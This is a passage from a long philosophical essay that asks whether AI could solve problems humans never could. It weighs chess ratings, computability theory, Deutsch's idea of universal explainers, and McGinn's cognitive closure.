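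The argument assumes that civilisation started soon after brains became good enough for it. But human brains reached today's range of sizes about 300,000 years ago, and for most of the time since, people may have lacked something else, such as dense enough populations. Even so, 300,000 years is only 6 per cent of five million years. If brains improved at a steady rate, humans would be only a little above the minimum needed for civilisation. They could be further above it if most of the improvement came late.

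Even if human intelligence is close to the minimum, the maximum might not be far above it. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired*, asks why humans could not already be at or near the maximum. The forum post *Limits to Learning* offers some support for this, noting that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins and octopuses have all ended up at similar levels of intelligence despite being on very different branches of the tree of life. But a crow has to carry its brain in flight and find food for it every day, and neither limit applies to a computer.

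Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) gives a more direct reason to think that intelligence can exceed the human level. People evolved to hunt and to argue over who gets the meat, so their brains are badly suited to science. Multiplying two three-digit numbers without paper takes trillions of synapse firings and a person's full concentration. Yudkowsky compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car ever built out of jelly. Cheap calculators have long beaten everyone at this sort of multiplication, so humans are very far from the limit in at least one kind of mental work, and probably in others too.

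But room for intelligence above the human level does not by itself imply another difference in kind. DragonGod's Turing machine differs in kind from a finite automaton, but making that Turing machine a billion times faster would not add to the problems it can eventually solve.

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees are cleverer than leopards, but leopards still kill them fairly often, and chimpanzees do not remake the forest to suit themselves. So the smarter animal does not generally come to dominate the others. Humans dominate chimpanzees, it seems, because they crossed a threshold that no other living species has crossed. The post leaves open whether another such threshold exists, and one commenter answered that nobody knows where it would be. A single example is weak evidence for predicting either that there is another or that there isn't.

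### One scale for all minds

Yudkowsky often draws intelligence as a horizontal line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end and the line continuing far to the right. He puts the two humans close together because their brains have the same parts, and because a chimpanzee could not tell which of them was Einstein. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected to the diagram, saying that Einstein should be far off to the right.

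In *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015), Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the course of AI, disputes some people's argument that AI would pass from the level of the least able human to that of the most able almost at once because all human brains are so alike. She compares brains to rocket cars that look the same, though some barely move because their fuel tanks are broken. Repairing one of these takes an afternoon, but designing a first car that goes equally slowly takes far longer, because the broken car already contains nearly all the engineering of a fast one. Harmful mutations may be what separates many weaker minds from stronger ones, in which case we can infer little from their similarity about how hard it is to build either. She adds that a dead person's brain also closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead person years ago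 and did not quickly reach that of a living one.

Grace still thinks that AI far beyond human abilities is likely. Yudkowsky has since admitted that he underestimated how long AI would take to cross the gap between the two humans on his line. We can't infer from either point how much room there is beyond Einstein on that line. But Grace's example of cars shows that a small difference in design can go with a large difference in performance. The human brain, which looks in many ways like a larger version of other primate brains, may be another example. If the line measures how far apart two designs are, we can't tell from it which problems each mind can solve.

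Kelly rejects the idea of ranking minds along a single line of intelligence. He argues that nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus in order, because each is good at different things. A squirrel, for example, remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop the same objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. Giving a mind a single score requires listing the kinds of task, deciding how much each one matters and combining the results. For any way of doing this, there is another about as plausible that gives a very different answer. They expect AI to keep combining superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make.

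*Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers with an example. If one person is better at composing music and his sister is better at writing novels, it is hard to say which of them is smarter, but if she is better at two thousand things and he is better at one, it is silly to insist that they are equal. This reply is sensible as far as practical consequences go, because an AI that was better at everything would come out ahead however anyone weighted the tasks.

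An AI could differ in kind from humans even if minds can't be ranked on a single scale. It would be enough for the AI to be able to solve one problem that humans never could, even if humans could solve others that it never could. Kelly expects people to build new kinds of mind that help solve problems "our intelligence alone cannot". He suggests that some of the hardest problems in science may require people to invent a new way of thinking first and then combine it with their own. He objects to calling such minds smarter than humans, but he comes closer than Vinding to accepting that an AI could solve problems humans never will.

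### The chess ratings

Chess has a numerical scale on which beginners, champions and computers all have a place, and Vinding uses it to test Yudkowsky's picture. Under the Elo system, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect to score

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

points per game, where a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. The highest rating that any human has reached is 2882, by Magnus Carlsen, and Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would have about 3600. He rounds the gap to 700 points. Then 10^(700/400) is about 56, and E is 1/57, or about 1.7 per cent. (Vinding says around 1.5.) In a hundred games, Carlsen could expect to get three or four draws and lose the rest.

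| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Expected score of the weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsen (2882) | Perfect player (3600) | 718 | 1.6% |
| "Expert" (2000 to 2199) | Carlsen | 683 to 882 | 0.6% to 1.9% |
| Novice (800) | Carlsen | 2,082 | about 1 in 160,000 |
| Beginner (300) | Carlsen | 2,582 | about 1 in 2.9 million |

On these figures, Carlsen is about as far from perfect play as an "Expert" is from Carlsen, and a beginner is much further away. Yudkowsky's line would lead us to expect the opposite. Vinding adds that computers first beat novices in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times more computing power.

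Much of the human range comes from training, however. Carlsen was once a beginner too, so the gap of more than 2,500 points is not a difference between two kinds of brain. In Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), Scott Alexander suggests that the worst human players may be close to the worst possible, since some hardly seem to look one move ahead. If so, the human range is wide partly because brains did not evolve to play chess, so it starts near the bottom.

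The ceiling of 3600 also looks doubtful. According to *ELO progression measured by year*, the best program on one list kept by CCRL, a group that tests chess engines, rose from 2921 in 2006 to 3479 in 2020, or about 40 points a year. At that rate, the best program was about three years from the ceiling when Vinding wrote. On the blitz list of CCRL (2026), which covers fast games, the engine Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3792 in May. If that rating were on the same scale as Carlsen's, the ceiling would be at least 192 points too low, and Carlsen could expect to score about 0.5 per cent against Stockfish.

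A chess engine's CCRL rating probably isn't on the same scale as Carlsen's rating, because CCRL's engines play one another and Carlsen earned his rating against people. The rating formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in a group would not change any prediction within the group. Two groups share a scale only if enough games connect them, which is why the chess site Lichess warns that ratings compare players only within the same pool. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in one variant of chess with shuffled starting positions and 3829 in another. Kaufman, in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, reports that two engine lists agree near 3500 but differ by 200 to 250 points for engines at the level of strong amateurs, and he attributes this to the programs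 that calculate the ratings.

In an older forum thread, *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, one participant used a rule of thumb for converting between human and engine ratings. The two scales match at 2800, and above that each CCRL point is worth about 0.7 of a human one. Stockfish's 3792 then becomes 2800 + 0.7 × 992, or about 3494. That is below Vinding's ceiling, so the engine ratings do not show that the estimate was wrong. Carlsen's expected score rises to 2.9 per cent, but he would lose nearly every game on either conversion.

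Draws make ratings near the top even harder to interpret. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. That is a score of 64 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 100 points. Without the draws it would be 87 per cent, equivalent to about 327 points. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if both sides play perfectly. If they are right, a player who never makes a losing mistake cannot lose to any opponent, however intelligent, so the rules of chess put a ceiling on ratings. Science and engineering have no such rules, and people working in them can build new instruments or invent new concepts, which a chess player cannot do during a game.

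Chess ratings could not show a difference in kind between AI and humans, even if they were perfectly comparable. Chess is finite, so people with unlimited time and paper could work out the best move in every position, and no engine can do better. Chimpanzees have no chess rating because they cannot learn the rules. If an AI exceeded humans in the way humans exceed chimpanzees, there would be something like a game whose rules people could not learn, and comparing scores in a game that people invented could not show that.

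## Are human minds universal, so that nothing can be out of their reach?

DragonGod believed that human minds are already universal, which would explain why no further step like the one from chimpanzees to humans could happen. The idea comes from the theory of computation, where "universal" has an exact meaning. A universal machine can compute anything that any other Turing machine can.

The weakest machine in the theory is the finite automaton. It reads a string of symbols once, from left to right, and its only memory is which of a fixed number of states it is in. A table gives the next state for each combination of current state and symbol. When the string ends, the automaton accepts or rejects it depending on the state it has reached. Two states, "even" and "odd", are enough to check whether a string contains an even number of a's, because the automaton can switch between them at every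 a.

Suppose we want an automaton that accepts exactly the strings made of n a's followed by n b's, such as aaabbb. This is the bracket problem in its simplest form, with every opening bracket before every closing one. If the automaton has only three states, it can't be in a different state after each of no a's, one a, two a's and three a's. Say that it is in the same state after one a as after three. A single b will then have the same effect in both cases, so if the automaton accepts ab, as it should, it also accepts aaab, which is wrong.

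The same argument works for any number of states k. There are k + 1 counts from 0 to k, so the automaton must be in the same state after reading i a's as after reading j a's, for some two different counts i and j. If it accepts i a's followed by i b's, it therefore also wrongly accepts j a's followed by i b's. Adding states can let the automaton handle longer strings correctly, but it will still make mistakes on some strings.

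A Turing machine also has a fixed number of states, but it can move back and forth along an unlimited tape and write on it. To check aaabbb, it crosses off the first a, moves right to cross off the first b, returns, and repeats. If the a's and b's run out together, it accepts the string. A few states are enough for strings of any length, because the machine keeps the count on the tape.

Other machines fall between these two and have more restricted kinds of memory. With a stack, for example, the machine can reach only the top item, as in a pile of plates.

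| Machine | Memory besides its states | A task that the machine above it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | None | (lowest level) |
| Pushdown automaton | One stack | n a's, then n b's |
| Nested stack automaton | Stacks inside a stack | n a's, then n b's, then n c's |
| Turing machine | A tape that it can read and rewrite anywhere | n blocks, each made of one a and n b's |

The table stops at the Turing machine because every other serious proposal for what it means to compute something by following rules has turned out to give the same set of tasks or a smaller one. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that a single Turing machine can imitate every other one, if it has a description of that machine on its tape. Such a machine is Turing-universal, and so is an ordinary laptop if it never runs out of storage. Quantum computers are faster at some tasks, but an ordinary computer can eventually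 calculate anything they can. The claim that nothing computes more than a Turing machine is not a theorem, because "following rules" is an informal idea, but nobody knows how to build a counterexample.

Even a universal computer cannot solve every problem. Turing proved that no Turing machine can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop. An AI running on ordinary chips has the same limit, however intelligent it is.

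### A person with pencil and paper

Turing based his machine on a person doing calculations on paper, so a patient person with enough paper can do whatever the machine does. In 1962 Marvin Minsky described a universal machine with seven states and four symbols, whose rules fit in a table of 28 entries. Anyone who can look up a rule, write a symbol and move one square along can therefore run any program, including a superintelligence's, if somebody supplies it.

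Without pencil and paper, humans may be lower in the table. In *Toward the quantification of cognition*, Granger (2020) asks what kind of machine would have the abilities that all humans have and other animals lack, such as the grammar of ordinary speech. He concludes that it would be a nested stack automaton, "markedly below" a Turing machine, and that other animals reach at most the level of a single stack. He treats advanced skills such as calculus separately, because people acquire them only through training and aids such as pencil and paper. If he is right, DragonGod's comparison needs a small correction, because humans reach the top level only when they write things down.

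Strictly speaking, no person or computer is universal, because none has unlimited storage. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is a finite automaton with about 2 to the power of 137 billion states, so the argument about a's and b's applies to it too. It is still useful to distinguish a machine that gets stuck when its memory fills up from one that can fetch more. People can fetch more until they have used up all the matter within reach. What they can solve in practice depends on how much they can do with that matter and how long it takes.

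Being able to run any program also doesn't mean being able to find the right one. The monkey with the extremely fast computer had universal hardware, but it didn't help the monkey get bananas. Trying every program in order of length would help people only if they could recognise the right one.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a case in which a man runs a program without understanding it. The man, who knows no Chinese, sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to compose answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. He still does not understand a word of Chinese. Searle used this "Chinese room" to argue that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. Many philosophers dispute that conclusion, but they mostly agree that the man does not understand Chinese. A popular reply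 is that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper does.

Now suppose that the rulebook is the program of a superintelligence. The man works through it for as long as it takes and writes down a theory of consciousness. If we judge by where the method came from, the AI has solved the problem and he has only carried out the steps. We can't infer from the theory of computation whether he would understand what he had written when he read it.

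### What would a universal learner be?

Universal hardware is also too common to explain why humans can do more than other animals. The first commercial microprocessor, Intel's 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, while an ant has about 250,000 neurons. Someone who could connect an ant's neurons however they liked could probably build a small universal computer from them. Yet nobody can teach an ant Minsky's 28 rules. If humans are universal in some sense that ants are not, that sense must concern what humans can learn and work out, starting from the brains they have.

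The theory of computation has no agreed definition of a universal learner to match its definition of a universal computer. To define one, we would have to say what there is to learn, what evidence the learner gets, and what counts as having learned it. Under one natural definition, we can prove that no such learner exists.

For any machine that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s from the digits so far, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong and another machine always gets right. Each digit in this sequence is the opposite of the first machine's prediction. If a simple machine guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which a child could continue. A cleverer machine needs a more complicated sequence, but a program can still produce it by running the machine and reversing its predictions. A second machine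 that runs this program gets every digit right. So although one computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, no predicting machine can learn every sequence that a program can produce. Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor in the 1960s that would eventually learn any such sequence, but no computer can carry out his method.

If human thought is computable, such a sequence exists for humanity as well, and an AI that could simulate humanity in full would predict it perfectly. This would technically be a difference in kind, but a trivial one, because the same method produces a sequence that the AI cannot predict, and because people could understand exactly why their own predictions kept failing. Perhaps humans are therefore universal in another sense: they cannot predict everything but can understand every explanation.

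### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who founded quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans are universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any mind can. He is answering the astronomer Martin Rees, who speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If this means that brains are too slow or have too little memory, Deutsch replies, people can use computers, as they have long used pencil and paper. If it means that some explanations would stay out of reach even with such help, Deutsch thinks it amounts to saying that the world is not explicable. He compares that to an appeal to the supernatural, no better than the Greek myth that winter comes because Persephone has gone to the underworld.

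In *David Deutsch*, an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. Brains can run any program, so their hardware limits them only in speed and memory. If somebody builds a computer faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Deutsch argues that special hardware wouldn't give another mind a kind of insight that humans could never have, because any part of a brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing chemical concentrations. A device that computed the same signals would do the same job. If a person had been born without the part of the brain needed for love, for instance, such a device would let them feel it.

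This argument assumes that a computer can imitate everything a brain does. The physicist Roger Penrose denies that, but if he is right, brains can do something that an AI on ordinary chips cannot. So his view does not support the idea that an AI could differ in kind from humans, as humans do from chimpanzees.

A more serious difficulty is that the person with the device is no longer the person we were asking about. Suppose an AI can understand some theory because it has a circuit that human brains lack. A mathematician with a copy of the circuit in her head might understand the theory too. If the change were gradual, she might feel like the same person throughout, but she could not explain the theory to her earlier self. Extra memory for her own notes, or extra speed for her own methods, seems a fair aid, like paper. But the circuit adds a new way of thinking, so a fair comparison between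 humans and AI has to exclude it for the same reason that it excludes genetic engineering. Patel also doubts that anyone could expand the memory and speed of a human brain so easily.

Deutsch guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could install a human mind in its brain, although he thinks that making them would be highly immoral. An ape has less memory, but people never use all of theirs at once. If rebuilding the brain is allowed, this reasoning implies that hardware does not put rockets beyond apes either. Apes lack the program, and they will not acquire it unless someone puts it there. An AI might likewise have a program that humans lack and could never arrive at by themselves. The argument about hardware cannot exclude this, so Deutsch's case depends on the software.

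### Is explaining all or nothing?

Deutsch holds that a mind either has the ability to explain completely or lacks it. In his book he describes several "jumps to universality", in which a small change to a limited system lets it do everything of its kind. For example, Roman numerals need new letters as numbers grow, but if each digit's value depends on its place, ten digits are enough to write every whole number. He thinks that human minds made a similar jump when they began to create explanations, and that a true artificial general intelligence will have to make the same jump and will gain the same universal ability.

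But the ten digits are universal only for whole numbers. Writing a third exactly would take infinitely many digits, and so would writing any irrational number. We can call a number system universal because we can specify which numbers it is meant to write. Turing's universal machine also has a definite task, which is to imitate every other Turing machine. But there is no definite list of what a universal mind would have to explain, so a mind that could explain everything it had ever thought to ask about would look universal to itself, whether or not it was.

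Patel raised another doubt with the example of a cat that opens a door. The cat has never seen another cat do this, but it climbs on a worktop, jumps onto the handle and sees whether the door opens. That looks like a guess followed by a test, which is how Deutsch describes science. If cats have some limited creativity, human creativity may be greater but still limited. Deutsch answered that the cat needs no creativity, because its genes contain a sophisticated program for dealing with places it has never seen, just as a wolf can chase a rabbit through unfamiliar trees. He said that a dog stuck in a bush just shakes itself until it gets out, because it has no notion of making matters briefly worse in order to escape. He added that no animal can make up a frightening story about a wolf, as people do round a fire.

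Deutsch may be right about cats, but someone who thinks human minds are limited can apply the same answer to humans. If an inherited program can let a cat open doors, which its ancestors never encountered, a more sophisticated one might let humans produce stories and physics but not some other things. To rule this out, Deutsch would need to show where creativity begins, and nobody yet knows how people create explanations.

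The best evidence on his side is that people understand so much that their brains didn't evolve to understand. Ancestral humans never needed to know about the insides of stars or the behaviour of electrons, yet people with similar brains worked out both. It would be strange for a collection of mental tools for hunting and gossip to work so well on quantum theory. This makes it likely that human understanding is very general, but it can't show that people could understand everything, since any subject they could never understand would be missing from the record of their successes.

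### The appeal to the supernatural

Deutsch's comparison with myth seems weaker than the rest of his case. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, yet it is not supernatural, and the world it describes is explicable. If a theory is beyond a certain mind, that shows a limit of that mind. To conclude from a human limit that the world is inexplicable, we would have to assume that humans can explain everything that anyone can, which is what Deutsch is trying to establish.

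Deutsch put the point better to Patel, who asked what could show that he was wrong. Deutsch said that no experiment could, because his claim is philosophical. He argues that claiming a particular thing is impossible is a bad explanation without an account of why. Without one, people could just as well claim that a robot with a script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Deutsch accepts limits that have been proved, and he points out that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that no proof can settle them either way. But he says that even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could write it down as f(x) and study its properties. They would lose some predictions but still understand the law.

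This is good advice about any particular puzzle. That nobody has explained consciousness yet is not enough reason to say nobody ever will, and McGinn's theory of cognitive closure is an attempt to supply one. But the lack of a reason to believe in a limit is not evidence that there is none. Chimpanzees have limits even though they could not explain what they lack.

### Differences among people

If every person is a universal explainer, nearly everyone should be able to understand quantum computing. Patel told Deutsch that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and he said people at that level cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether those people could have invented one of Deutsch's algorithms. If they could not, the ability to explain things seems to come in degrees, and we would have no reason to think that the most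 gifted humans have reached the highest degree.

Deutsch replied that apart from brain damage, such differences come from what people know and what they want. He mentioned his friend Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work of learning it. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to emigrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. He thinks someone who can't read a driving licence is like a person from another culture, who would have to learn far more than a language before physics made sense to them.

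This is a fair reply in the case of the literacy survey. Its 1993 report noted that a quarter of the people at the lowest level were immigrants who may have been just learning English, and that nearly two-thirds had left school before finishing. A low score on a reading test is weak evidence of what the same person could have understood with a different education.

Patel's other evidence is harder to explain this way. He said that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at 0.8, about as closely as one person's scores on two different days. On the usual scale, such twins would differ by about 8 points on average, while two strangers differ by about 17. That correlation is at the high end, but Thomas Bouchard's 1990 Minnesota study of twins raised apart also attributed about 70 per cent of the variation in IQ to genes. If differences came only from knowledge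 and interest, it would be odd for twins in different homes to end up with such similar amounts of both.

Deutsch suggested that the cause might be something nobody has thought to control for. Identical twins look alike, so perhaps some detail of a child's appearance affects how adults treat the child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half, and that treatment affects the child's IQ. Parents need not know they are doing this. This is possible, but the detail would have to affect unrelated families in much the same way and matter more than all the differences between their homes. Nobody has identified such a detail. Someone could explain away almost any result by supposing an unknown cause like this, and Deutsch criticizes claims about limits to understanding for the same fault. The simpler explanation is that genes affect how easily people learn.

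Deutsch allows that genes can influence a mind's software as well as its hardware, but says this inborn software can change over a lifetime. We can't tell from twin studies whether he is right. They compare people after similar lengths of schooling, mostly in rich countries, and an IQ test measures how well someone does in an hour or two. Two people who could understand the same things, one in a week and the other in a year, would get very different scores. Twin evidence therefore counts against Deutsch's account of why people differ, but not against the claim that they have the same reach in principle.

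He could also concede that some individuals can't understand some things and still keep the larger argument, since the solver here is a whole civilisation. If only one person in a thousand can understand quantum computing, humanity still understands it. But he would then have to explain why an all-or-nothing ability varies so much among people who all have it. Differences in speed and memory would be a natural explanation, but that would reintroduce the hardware differences he wanted to minimise.

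### Are humans general at all?

In *Human ≠ AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans are not universal learners. He calls an agent general if it can learn anything another agent can learn, so a single task that some agent can learn and humans cannot would prove his point. He lists things that narrow AI programs could already do, such as estimating what someone's face looks like from their voice, recovering passwords from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of the retina whether a person smokes. He believes no human could learn these without a computer. He suggests that one way to show this is to estimate how fast a person learns such a task and check whether a 120-year lifespan would be enough.

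Yampolskiy borrows an example from the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting them in a newborn baby and inserting a device that permanently reconnects them at random. Every point of the picture would still reach the brain, but in the wrong place. The visual part of the brain depends on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the scene, so LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

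He is probably right about the child, but people could solve the problem in another way. The number of possible arrangements has more than five million digits, which is far too many to try. But neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so scientists could record the signals for a while and calculate how often each pair of fibres is active together. A million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, which is easy for a computer and possible in principle by hand. The pairs that agree most often are neighbours, and from enough neighbours the scientists could rebuild the whole picture, though they would not know at first whether it was upside down or back to front. A second device could then restore the fibres' correct order.

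The same is true of several other examples in the paper, which Yampolskiy quotes from the AI researcher François Chollet. People are quite good at sketching a short route through a set of points, but they are worse at finding the longest route than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. However, people invented that rule, and anyone with a ruler can follow it. People can hardly picture four dimensions, but mathematicians routinely prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes. In each case the brain has no talent for the task, so people turn it into symbols and rules. The picture of the retina is a better example, because a program found a pattern in it that doctors had missed. Even so, people could measure the blood vessels in thousands of pictures and test one feature after another, so doctors may have missed the pattern only because nobody had looked for it.

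Yampolskiy's argument therefore applies to one unaided person with a human lifespan, as he acknowledges by writing of "computer-unaided humans", and not to a civilisation that has paper, computers and no deadline. His definition is also too strict to separate humans from machines. For any computable predictor, some sequences always defeat it, so no computable agent can learn everything that other agents can, and no AI would be general in this sense either. Chollet concludes more cautiously that generality is a matter of degree and that humans are general only within the range of tasks evolution prepared them for.

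LeCun also says that people think they are general because they can't imagine the tasks outside their comprehension. This explanation applies to Deutsch as well, and it may be true, but it is no more testable than Deutsch's claim that there are no such tasks.

### Deutsch and Altman on quantum gravity

On 24 September 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was on stage in Berlin when his host surprised him by connecting Deutsch by video from Oxford, according to TelecomLive's *‘Would that be enough to convince you’*. Altman proposed a test for general intelligence in which a future model, GPT-8, would work out a theory of quantum gravity, reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and explain how it had done this and why it had chosen that problem. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that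 Deutsch agreed this would be convincing. He said that people know other people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, which a program that turns prompts into output does not do.

He had long held that progress in AI is not progress towards general intelligence, as Siskin noted in *Knowledge Creation and AI* after an earlier talk, and that a true general intelligence would be a person. He seems to have kept this view. The University of Oxford's seminar series *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* lists him as the speaker on 30 July 2026, with the title "Limitations of the LLM Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence". (LLMs, or large language models, are systems like GPT.) That date was before the most famous mathematical results of the autumn.

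By late November, AI had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, and to produce what VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) calls a candidate framework for quantum gravity, which is not yet a solution. But the systems had not chosen their problems in the way that Altman described. VentureBeat says that human researchers still set the agenda. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank points out that for the results of September and October, people gave the AI both the problems and the history of earlier work on them. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in the blog The Algorithmic Bridge, said before the Riemann proof that the company's Astra model was not posing interesting new conjectures.

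A colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI is not creative, because no AI has come up with a question as good as Riemann's. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) calls this moving the goalposts. The charge may be fair to his colleague but not to Deutsch, who had accepted Altman's test more than a year earlier. That test included choosing the problem. The proofs raise a different difficulty for Deutsch. If these systems are not universal explainers, they still solved a problem that universal explainers had worked on since 1859. In that case, being a universal explainer does not determine who can solve more problems, at least in the time people have.

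The test cannot show whether an AI could solve problems that humans never will. If GPT-8 passed, then on Deutsch's theory it would be a universal explainer, with the same reach in principle as any human. If it produced a theory of gravity that worked but that no human could ever follow, it would fail, because it could not tell Deutsch a story he would understand. Yet such a theory would be the best possible evidence of a difference in kind.

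## Are there truths that human minds are not built to grasp?

Several philosophers think so, and they try to explain why there should be a limit, as Deutsch asks. The linguist Noam Chomsky starts from the fact that children learn to speak quickly and from patchy evidence. He explains this by an inborn faculty suited to languages with a human kind of grammar. On this account, a child could not pick up a language with a very different grammar in the same way. Chomsky thinks that people also have a "science-forming faculty", which makes some theories easy for them to think of and rules out others. He calls a question a "problem" if humans could in principle answer it and a "mystery" if they could not. Heredity was a problem, and the discovery of DNA largely solved it. He suspects that people's free and creative use of language is a mystery.

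McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, quotes a passage in which Chomsky allows for two ways that humans might fail to find a theory. Human minds might be unable to form the theory, which would put it out of reach in principle. Or the theory might be within reach in principle but come so late in the order in which people think of theories that they never get to it under real conditions.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a more general argument in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). Anything that learns must have some built-in structure, since things without any, such as bricks, don't learn. Structure restricts what a mind can believe, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Fodor calls a mind with such limits "epistemically bounded". His argument covers every possible mind, so it implies that an AI would be bounded too, though perhaps in different ways.

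Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, accepts that human thought has limits but denies that any truths must therefore lie beyond it. He imagines one creature that gives a location by two coordinates and another that divides a map into squares, then into smaller squares, and so on. Neither can think in the other's way, yet both can pick out any spot as precisely as they like. Similarly, a bat hears where a fly is and a frog sees it. These examples show that Fodor's conclusion does not follow automatically. But some limits make a result impossible by any method. A finite automaton, for example, cannot check nested brackets of every depth. Fodor's argument does not establish which kind of limit humans have.

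In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel points out that some people never develop beyond the mental age of nine and cannot understand relativity. He then imagines a species in which everyone is like this. Its members would have a language and know a good deal about the world, and relativity would be just as true even if nobody cleverer existed. Nagel thinks that humans are probably in a similar position. His example makes it hard to deny that such limits are possible, though he doesn't identify any particular truth that humans cannot reach.

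### McGinn's list

McGinn tries to identify truths that human minds cannot grasp. His 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if that type of mind cannot grasp it using the ways it has of forming concepts. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real.

On this definition, a mind may notice a problem and still be closed to the solution. In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) imagines intelligent beings who understand gaps between objects but cannot form the idea of a gap inside one. They think of each object as solid all the way through, so they might well ask how anything can be squeezed into a smaller space. The answer, which is elementary science for us, is that matter consists of atoms with gaps between them. To these beings the question would look like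 a deep philosophical puzzle, and some might conclude that squeezing was a miracle.

McGinn thinks that human minds cannot grasp how the brain produces consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains why its activity produces experiences, and there are two ways to look for it. People can examine their own experiences, but this doesn't reveal how those experiences depend on the brain. Or they can study the brain, but there they only ever observe matter arranged in space, and he argues that theories designed to explain such observations will never need to mention experience. He therefore concludes that humans cannot form the concept they would need to understand this property.

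By 1993 McGinn had extended this diagnosis to five more subjects: the self, how thoughts can be about things, free will, knowledge that doesn't depend on experience (as in mathematics), and knowledge in general. In each case, he says, philosophers keep returning to the same four unsatisfactory responses. With consciousness, for example, some reduce it to a physical process, some call it a basic fact that has no explanation, some appeal to something supernatural, and some deny that it exists. McGinn thinks philosophers repeat these responses because the correct answer is not available to them.

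McGinn also offers a guess about what human minds lack, which he calls the CALM conjecture, short for "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings". People understand a subject by finding its basic elements and the rules for combining them. Words make sentences, particles make objects, and lines and planes make solid shapes. He suspects this habit comes from language and the way we see things in space. But an experience of red does not seem to consist of neurons the way a sentence consists of words. If it doesn't, no theory of the kind people can understand will explain it. A mind that worked differently might find consciousness easy to understand but be baffled by the movement of the planets.

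An AI could be such a mind, so McGinn's theory allows for a difference in kind between AI and humans. But today's language models learn mainly from human text, so if the habit of thinking in combinations comes from language, they may have acquired it too.

The conjecture is doubtful. Vlerick points out that sciences driven by statistics, such as economics and epidemiology, don't seem to fit it. Quantum entanglement is an even harder case. When two particles are entangled, the most complete description of each one on its own leaves out facts about the pair, so we cannot work out the whole from its parts. Yet physicists routinely work with entangled particles. McGinn could answer that they still use rules for combining mathematical elements. But if CALM is loose enough to include entanglement, it may also include the true theory of consciousness.

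### Quantum mechanics without intuition

McGinn often describes how bewildering these problems feel, saying for instance that the head "spins in theoretical disarray". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that this bewilderment is evidence for a different conclusion from the one McGinn draws. They distinguish representational closure, the inability in principle to produce the true theory of something, from psychological closure, the inability in principle to grasp that theory intuitively. People could be subject to both, either one alone, or neither, which makes four possible situations.

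| Can people produce the true theory? | Do they have an intuitive grasp? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The Earth goes round the Sun |
| No | No | Consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| No | Only of a false theory | A philosopher who is content with a mistaken theory of consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |

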